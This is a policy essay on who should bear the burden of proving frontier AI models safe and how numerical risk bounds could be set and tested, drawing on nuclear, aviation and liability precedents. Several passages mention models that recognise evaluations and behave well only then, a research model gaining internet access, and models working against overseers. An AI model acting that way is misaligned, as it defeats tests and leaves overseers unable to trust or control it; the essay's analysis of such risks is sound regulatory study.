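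A licence is the more familiar way to put the burden on the applicant. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That same year, a framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. The licence would have required a company to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. A company could have all four programmes and still have an unsafe model, so the licence would not have been proof of safety.

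Senator Adam Schiff of California has revived the idea in the MONITOR Act, which was introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The regulator would be a new office in the Commerce Department with its own system of evaluations, as in the draft SAFE AI Act. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised a proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors could give a licensing office evidence that the applicant did not select.

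Under a licensing rule, the model in the example stays in the laboratory until an official approves its release. An overworked office could delay a harmless model for months or approve a dangerous one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a different plan for a mandatory check before release, which would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department. It concludes that the check would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

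The FRONTIER Act leaves more of the burden on the government. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four other members, and the U.S. House referred it to committee the same day. The six sponsors are split evenly between the two parties. A release from Obernolte's office says the bill would protect against catastrophe without slowing innovation.

Its July text requires the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. The company has 14 days to say how it has addressed or will address any failings, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. A company that skips these steps risks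 a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A bad opinion carries no penalty in itself, so the company may carry on. But if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model.

At a hearing on a suspension, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A federal court can later overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Both standards are easy for a government to meet. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also defines the danger more broadly than the word "imminent" suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is one that is foreseeable and material, so a risk can exist today even if the disaster would come years later. On that reading,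 a 20 percent chance that a model will help novices make a pathogen would justify an order, and the main uncertainty is whether the Secretary would issue one.

Under the July text, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the emergency order would have been the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who quietly held up a release for that reason would have been acting outside the law, and the developer could have sued. The original bill would also have overridden state laws on transparency, audit and incident reporting, but Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

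Anthropic's draft bill puts the government in a much weaker position. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after the company circulated it to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes how it would work. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model poses a risk, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public (B in the formula above), but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone (H).

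The draft would also weaken the evidence, because evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. However, Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state law and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

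| Design | Who must prove something | What they must prove | The model with a 20 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version | The developer, by its own certificate | That it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Loses the exemption and takes on safety duties |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, as applicant | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Stays unreleased until the regulator approves it |
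| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Goes on sale unless the Secretary acts |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, in court | A detailed case that the model poses a risk | Goes on sale unless a judge agrees with the department |

A serious argument for involving a judge is that an official who dislikes a company can use a licensing system against it without proving anything, by leaving its application unanswered. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the fears of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. A deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of such abuse while still requiring the developer to prove its case. The draft instead protects all developers from all officials, including officials who are right that a model is dangerous.

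### Liability with a way out

Aguirre's tiers already require safety cases for the more powerful systems, and he would also use the courts to shift the burden of proof. He proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which means the developer would pay even if it had been careful. A developer with an approved safety case would get an exemption, known as a safe harbour, and return to ordinary liability, under which the victim has to prove fault.

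The scheme makes an approved safety case worth money to the developer. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer faces an expected cost of $50 million a year. If victims could prove fault only one time in ten, ordinary liability would cost it $5 million, so approval would be worth $45 million a year. This incentive works without an official forbidding anything. But no company can pay more than it owns. A developer worth $20 billion has the same amount to lose from a $50 billion disaster as from a $5 trillion one, so liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest. Aguirre's scheme backs up liability with approvals and caps.

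The Institute for Security and Technology is warier of exemptions. It argues that holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give their other duties consequences, although this principle still needs a workable standard. The FRONTIER Act grants verifiers a broad exemption. A victim could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. If developers also had a safe harbour, the victims of a disaster would bear most of the burden of proof.

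### Why the developer might carry the burden

The most practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the information. It chose the training data, ran the tests and can read the internal logs. If the government must prove danger, it has to rely largely on the developer's evidence. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own safety commitments.

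The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to test its models. If the government must prove danger, a company has the same reason not to look for it that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. Affirmative safety reverses the incentive, since an untested model cannot pass. A company would still prefer easy tests to hard ones, so somebody else needs to choose at least some of them.

Other dangerous industries already work this way. Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage will be rare enough. They also cite infant cribs, so the principle is not limited to products that could cause a catastrophe.

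International environmental law is a weaker precedent for requiring proof of safety than its reputation suggests. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This precautionary principle lets a government act on inconclusive evidence, but does not require a company to prove that its activity is safe. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

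Some international texts do reverse the burden of proof. Under the World Charter for Nature, a non-binding text that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, the proponents of a risky activity should show that its benefits outweigh the likely damage, and should not proceed if its possible effects are poorly understood. The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea, which binds its parties, prohibits dumping any waste except a short list of materials that still need a permit. States can evidently agree to put the burden on whoever creates the risk, but they have to write that into the treaty.

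### Whether anyone can show safety yet

Critics of affirmative safety reply that nobody knows how to demonstrate it for a frontier model, and its advocates largely agree about the state of the science. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into the inner workings of neural networks had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They knew of no method that guaranteed a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately, and noted that models could sometimes recognise a test. AI developers have no figure for how often a model will deceive them that is comparable to the failure rates for pumps and valves available to reactor designers. A law that demands strong evidence that does not exist in effect bans the most capable models.

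Miotti treats the same facts as a reason for the rule, because if experts do not know how to control the systems that companies are trying to build, the rule should stop those companies. This position is consistent, but the comparison with ordinary product safety no longer holds, since crib makers can pass their test. Anyone who defends a test that no frontier developer can pass has to argue that stopping is worth the lost benefits, including medical and scientific ones, for as long as the evidence is missing.

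A less drastic option is to require different evidence for different models. A developer may be able to show that a limited model cannot cause a catastrophe long before anyone can show that a highly capable one is trustworthy. A legal requirement would also give companies a reason to pay for the missing research, but it would give them an equally good reason to produce flawed safety cases like the Nimrod's.

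Anthropic's latest risk report shows roughly how far this answer goes. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), was that Anthropic was right. But METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

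Anthropic would therefore meet a standard of "more likely than not" and fail one that required confidence, just like the developer in the example. METR also agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. *Safety Cases* calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, and each more capable model will weaken it. The review supports the point about information too, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

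OpenAI's recent changes are a better test of arguments from control. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and would require a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

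An outside examiner could check several of these claims, for example by trying to reach the internet from a training machine, or by ordering a halt and timing how long it takes. A regulator could demand this kind of evidence now, without waiting for a reliable way to determine a model's motives. But it covers only part of the argument, because a model may do a great deal in 35 seconds, and somebody has to notice the problem before ordering the halt. OpenAI also remains free to decide how strong its own safety cases must be. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a public official would take over the final decision on release, and OpenAI's review would become the basis for its application.

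## How low a risk bound should be

An official who decides on a developer's application needs to know how much risk is too much. A risk bound would set that limit as a number, but none of the AI laws now in force contains one. In ordinary risk management, the limit is set first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or measures a hazard. Otherwise a developer could measure its model's risk and then declare that amount acceptable.

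### What a bound has to state

A risk bound must specify the harm, whose models it covers, the time period and the confidence required, as well as a probability such as "one in a million." For example, a law might require that the chance of one company's models killing 100 or more people stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and that the company show this with 95 percent confidence. Changing any of these terms changes how much risk the law allows.

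The harm could be anything from the 50 deaths specified in California's SB 53 to human extinction. The period matters because risk builds up. A steady risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a century. The unit the ceiling applies to could be a model, a company or the whole industry. If each company gets its own ceiling, ten companies may together create ten times the risk of one.

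A legal limit on risk can easily omit how confident evaluators must be that a model meets it. Suppose evaluators think a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is probably 1 in 100 million, but see a 10 percent chance that they have misunderstood the model and the risk is 1 in 10,000. The likelier value is well below a ceiling of 1 in a million, but the probability-weighted average is about 1 in 100,000, which exceeds it. The model would also fail a rule that required 95 percent confidence, because the evaluators are only 90 percent confident that the risk is below the ceiling.

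*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for best estimates of risk where practicable, because the British risk levels came from real industrial data. No such data exist for AI catastrophes, so legislators would need to specify which kind of estimate counts.

They would also have to choose between a ceiling on probability and a ceiling on expected harm. If H is the harm in a year, these are

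P(H ≥ L) ≤ p and Σ pᵢhᵢ ≤ E

where L is the size of harm that counts, p is its highest permitted probability, and E is the highest permitted expected harm. The two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose model A has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and model B has a one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion. Model A's expected harm is one death a year and model B's is eight. If accidents that kill 100 or more people must be rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, A fails and B passes. If the ceiling is five expected deaths a year, A passes and B fails.

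Nuclear regulators partly avoid this problem by setting different frequency limits for accidents of different severity. In ONR's draft, accidents that give someone outside the site a radiation dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts are unacceptable if expected more than once in ten years. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts, the limit is once in 10,000 years. Each tenfold increase in the dose lowers the permitted frequency tenfold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that governments should similarly set acceptable levels of AI risk "for each type of consequence".

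### Levels in nuclear power and aviation

Britain uses two levels for each kind of nuclear risk. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The upper level for workers is 1 in 1,000. These figures measure the risk to one person, though they are often mistaken for the chance of a reactor accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has separate levels of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents at a site that would eventually kill 100 or more people.

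Most nuclear activities fall between the two levels, where the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. At that factor, a measure that prevents £1 million of expected harm would be compulsory unless it cost more than about £10 million.

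The American approach sets goals for nuclear risk relative to the other risks people face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. A second goal applies the same percentage to the risk of dying of cancer. When the commission adopted the goals in 1986, an average American had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

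American and European regulations require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance explains how regulators derived this number. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them were caused by failures in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

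The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each type of failure. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year and had 100 such types of failure, each at the limit, would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophe each year. That sounds far less impressive, but it is the same standard expressed per year for the whole aircraft.

Many of these numbers are also not legally binding. The American safety goals were a policy statement, not a regulation. In Britain, only the radiation dose limits bind operators by law, and the other levels guide inspectors. A plant above a level classed as unacceptable may keep running if its operator shows that no improvement is practicable in the short term, though the regulator will consider closing it. Aviation comes closest to a hard limit, because a manufacturer must show that catastrophic failures are rare enough before a new airliner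 can be certified.

### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell proposes a much lower ceiling for the risk of human extinction. He gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted confidence that the danger from AI was no greater than, or comparable to, the background risk from asteroids and similar events. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which matches his figure.

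He reached a similar figure with a different argument in a newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). If people accept a one in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, he argued, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction. He concluded that current AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

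The meltdown figure is stricter than actual regulation. The American benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 a year, although new designs do much better. British inspectors stop pressing for improvements against accidents that kill 100 or more people once the risk falls to one in 10 million. If Russell had started from the level that Britain calls unacceptable for those accidents, he would have reached a ceiling between one in a million and one in 10 million by the same reasoning.

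His step from meltdown to extinction, on the other hand, is lenient, because it lowers the ceiling only 10 to 100 times for a disaster that would kill vastly more people. An extinction risk of one in 100 million a year still means an expected 80 deaths a year. The ceiling would have to be about one in 8 trillion to match the expected toll of a 100-death accident at the level Britain treats as unacceptable.

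Comparing Russell's bound with AI executives' estimates takes care. The interview lists 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google, but gives no time period for any of them. The harm also varies. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei's 25 percent was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

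Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did specify both. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports his personal estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. To turn a probability P over n years into a constant yearly one, the formula is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10 percent risk over ten years works out to 1.05 percent a year, about a million times Russell's bound. The same risk over a century works out to about 0.1 percent a year, or 100,000 times the bound. Russell's range of "100,000 to a million" therefore fits a 10 percent risk over any period from ten years to a hundred.

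The risk levels used in other industries provide a check that does not depend on Russell's reasoning. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A limit on one person's risk of death can therefore serve as a very lenient limit on the risk of extinction.

| Level, applied to extinction | Yearly ceiling | How far 1 percent a year exceeds it |
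|---|---|---|
| ONR: unacceptable for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| ONR: unacceptable for accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| ONR: broadly acceptable for one person | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 times |
| NRC: goal for prompt deaths | about 1 in 2 million | 20,000 times |
| ONR: broadly acceptable for accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 times |
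| Russell | 1 in 100 million | 1 million times |

If Hubinger is roughly right, AI fails at every one of these levels, so the choice between them makes no difference. The choice matters to people who think the danger is far smaller. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, for example, would be tolerable by the British standard for individuals but 1,000 times too high by Russell's.

### Dividing a bound among models

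Russell's ceiling presumably covers all AI systems together, since he asks what humanity would accept. A regulator that approves models one at a time has to divide such a total. Suppose the ceiling for the whole industry is one in a million a year and developers release 30 models a year. An equal share for each is

(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 in 100 million

Simple division works because, when probabilities are this small, the chance that at least one model causes the disaster is almost exactly the sum of the models' separate chances. The chance is lower than that sum if the same event would set off several models.

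Without a limit on the total risk from all models, the risk grows with every release. Häggström (2025) makes this point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, using the example of a person who would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction. If regulators applied that figure to each new model from each company, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

An equal share is only a starting point. Models stay in use after the year of their release, and if each remains in service for three years, 90 are running at once and the share falls to about 1 in 90 million. Equal shares would be too strict, however, if all 30 models came from similar training methods and would fail in the same circumstances, because the total risk would then be little more than that of one model. Agents from different companies might also cause a disaster together that none would cause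 alone, and no model's share covers that risk.

The regulator could instead give each company a share of the allowed risk. With five frontier developers, each would get 1 in 5 million a year, which it could use for one risky model or many safe ones. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies, but it gives existing companies the whole allowance, so a newcomer could not start until the regulator took some back.

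Yearly totals can also hide short periods of high risk. A one-week experiment with a risk equivalent to 1 in 20,000 a year would use up the industry's entire allowance of one in a million, but it might look harmless if the company averaged the risk over the year. ONR tells inspectors not to accept such averaging as the only justification for a period of heightened risk, and to be wary of operators who keep extending such periods.

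### Whether benefits may offset the risk

The 2 percent in Häggström's example comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It is his "Faust parameter", his term for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He chose such a large number because he thinks other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might remove them. Spread over ten years, his figure is about 200,000 times Russell's bound.

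That argument compares building advanced AI with never building it, whereas a risk bound might only delay it. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and AI would eliminate them. A ten-year delay would then add about 1 percentage point of extinction risk. If survival is all that matters, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. Hubinger's estimate is high enough for such a reduction to be possible, but anyone who puts the total risk from AI below 1 percent should reject a ten-year delay.

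Benefits to people now alive make a stronger case against waiting. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If advanced AI could soon prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay might lead to nearly as many expected deaths as a 0.75 percent chance of killing everyone. The argument depends on AI preventing those deaths soon and on leaving out future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them raises the expected toll of a one in a million chance of extinction from 8,000 deaths to 10 billion. Häggström considers counting them an impractical detour, since the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

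British nuclear policy limits how far benefits can justify a risk. ONR defines a tolerable risk as one that people will live with to secure certain benefits, provided that someone controls it properly and keeps trying to reduce it. Above an upper level, a risk is unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. The FRONTIER Act compares benefits and risks without setting such a level. A legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum risk that applies whatever the benefits, and weighing risks against benefits only below it.

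### Absolute and marginal risk

Developers often prefer to count only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. If terrorists have a 1 percent chance of carrying out a major biological attack this year, and a new model raises that to 1.1 percent, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. It seems unfair to blame the developer for the original 1 percent. The American nuclear goals also limit the risk added to existing risk.

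How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. If developers compare each model with those already on sale, thirty releases could each add a minor-looking 0.1 percentage points and together raise the total from 1 to 4 percent. A company could also argue that its model adds nothing because a rival is about to release something similar, and the rival could say the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises comparing models with "appropriate base cases" to tell minimal increases in risk from substantial ones. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before a certain date, would stop the total from rising through small increases.

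The distinction between total and marginal risk matters mostly for misuse, because people could do some of that harm without AI. Without advanced AI, no AI system could escape human control, so nearly all of that risk is marginal.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Russell objects to the present arrangement partly on grounds of authority. He said that governments that let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of a total dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

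Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a whole population. Giving every person a veto would block almost every large project, but without one, some people bear a risk they never agreed to. Häggström therefore looks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, though he saw neither condition met in 2025.

Britain's nuclear risk levels show a more modest way to get public approval. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector recommended that the government's safety agency publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The agency published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992, and the current levels derive from that work. Any country could do the same for AI, but its citizens could not consent on behalf of people elsewhere, who would die in the same catastrophe. Only an international agreement would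 come close to getting everyone's consent to a risk of extinction.

### Whether such small numbers mean anything

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that treating these percentages like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision". He distinguishes risk, which has a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases from which to build one, and he puts human extinction in the second category. A figure such as 10 percent then expresses someone's degree of confidence. He does not conclude that the danger is unreal.

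The nuclear regulator ONR does not use its numerical framework for security against deliberate attacks, because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts in ways that numerical estimates capture badly. Terrorists who use AI are such adversaries, and a model that works against its overseers would be another. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical bounds on accidents much more strongly than bounds on these two dangers, which are among those that most worry AI researchers.

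One reply is that a bound can be useful even if estimates are very rough. If an estimate of 1 percent a year were a thousand times too high, the true risk would still exceed a ceiling of one in a million. The objection is stronger near the ceiling, where a developer claims that its model just passes and nobody can tell whether the true risk is ten times higher.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using a risk bound indirectly for now. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would bring a model to that level and use those capabilities as the main test in its decisions. For example, a company that will not accept more than a certain increase in the chance of a biological attack might set a limit on how much help a model can give a novice in the laboratory. Evaluators can test for such help more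 reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack. The authors regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying levels of risk, and would give those levels a more direct role as estimates improve.

Raman and colleagues, who also favour affirmative safety, recommend that companies, governments and outside groups discuss where to set such levels, with lower permitted likelihoods for more severe outcomes. They do not propose a general number, and warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only "a very broad plausible range". To allow for this uncertainty, they propose a margin of safety. If a regulator wants the true risk to stay below one in a million and believes that estimates could be a hundred times too low, it should approve only models whose estimated risk is below one in 100 million.

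## Whether the risk can be measured against a bound

The most direct way to show that a model's risk is below a numerical bound is to run the model many times and count the failures. Even if it never fails, the result is only limited evidence that the risk is below the bound.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of a failure, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, an evaluator sets that chance equal to 5 percent:

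(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an evaluator who runs 300 trials without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million.

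These are failures per trial, while a risk bound usually covers a year. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and the law limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe to one in a million. The risk per conversation can then be at most about 3 in 10¹⁸. To show that, the developer would need roughly 10¹⁸ test conversations without a failure, which would take three million years at a billion a day.

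Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs did not solve the problem. Extrapolating from the debugging record of a real program, Butler and Finelli estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed to make it reliable enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

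Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds are even that it will last as long again. To expect a billion hours of safe running with even odds, the observer must first watch a billion hours of it.

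A developer's good history helps only a little. If all n earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will. A company whose last ten models all stayed under a risk bound would still have a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, of breaching it with the next. This assumes that somebody could tell that the first ten had complied.

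The reliability of some systems can be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but take little time to test. If a program acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. Some AI safeguards fit this description. OpenAI could order its emergency system to halt a job 3,000 times under realistic conditions, and if every halt worked, it could be confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 orders. But this would not measure how often the model does something that requires a halt.

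### Why AI models are harder to test than aircraft software

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to apply results from one setting to another. A flight-control program is used for a narrow task, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Some users are attackers who search for inputs that make the model fail and then share them, so failures in use are neither random nor independent.

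Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a bigger problem for the statistics. Suppose a model passes three million trials but recognised 99 percent of them and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 30,000 trials show how it behaves in normal use, so the true bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. The evaluators would not know which 30,000 those were. If the model recognised every trial, its perfect record would be compatible with any failure rate in normal use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

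Developers also keep changing their models. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, so Littlewood and Strigini would trust a repaired program only after another long run without failures. By that standard, a company that updates its model every month would have to begin a new run with each update.

Combining safeguards would greatly reduce the testing needed if they failed independently, but they may not. If each of two monitors misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Each monitor would then need about 3,000 clean trials instead of three million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because different programmers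 find the same things difficult. Two AI monitors trained on similar data could easily miss the same dangerous actions too.

### Building a total from smaller parts

When engineers can't feasibly test a whole system, they calculate its risk from parts they can study. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 did this for nuclear power by dividing accidents into sequences of smaller failures and estimating the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe how researchers are adapting the method to AI.

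In one leading version, analysts first choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against a small company. They divide the attack into steps, then estimate how often gangs try it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for a world without AI, then use a model's test scores to judge how far the model would change each one. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from the plausible range of every estimate, which produces a range for the total risk.

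Because an attack succeeds only if every step does, the probabilities multiply. An attack with five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, works about 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 70 percent, the attack works about 17 percent of the time, more than five times as often.

Most of these numbers come from expert judgment. A test score shows that a model can perform a task under controlled conditions, but someone has to judge what that means for a real attack against an active defender. Analysts usually question experts through a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough. Skilled general forecasters might fill some of the gap, and researchers have also asked language models to stand in for the experts.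 This is cheap, and some of the answers have been close to those of human experts, but it is circular because the risk estimate comes from the same kind of system whose risk is in question.

A total built this way covers only the scenarios someone thought of. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, whereas a legal limit requires an upper bound. Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links quickly becomes a lot of work, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

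### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, contains a full example. For each type of attack, the formula is

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm when it does. The authors apply it to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026.

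They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that public access to the model would lead to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of the new ones would succeed:

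5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
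| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Data theft and extortion | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four advanced types together | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

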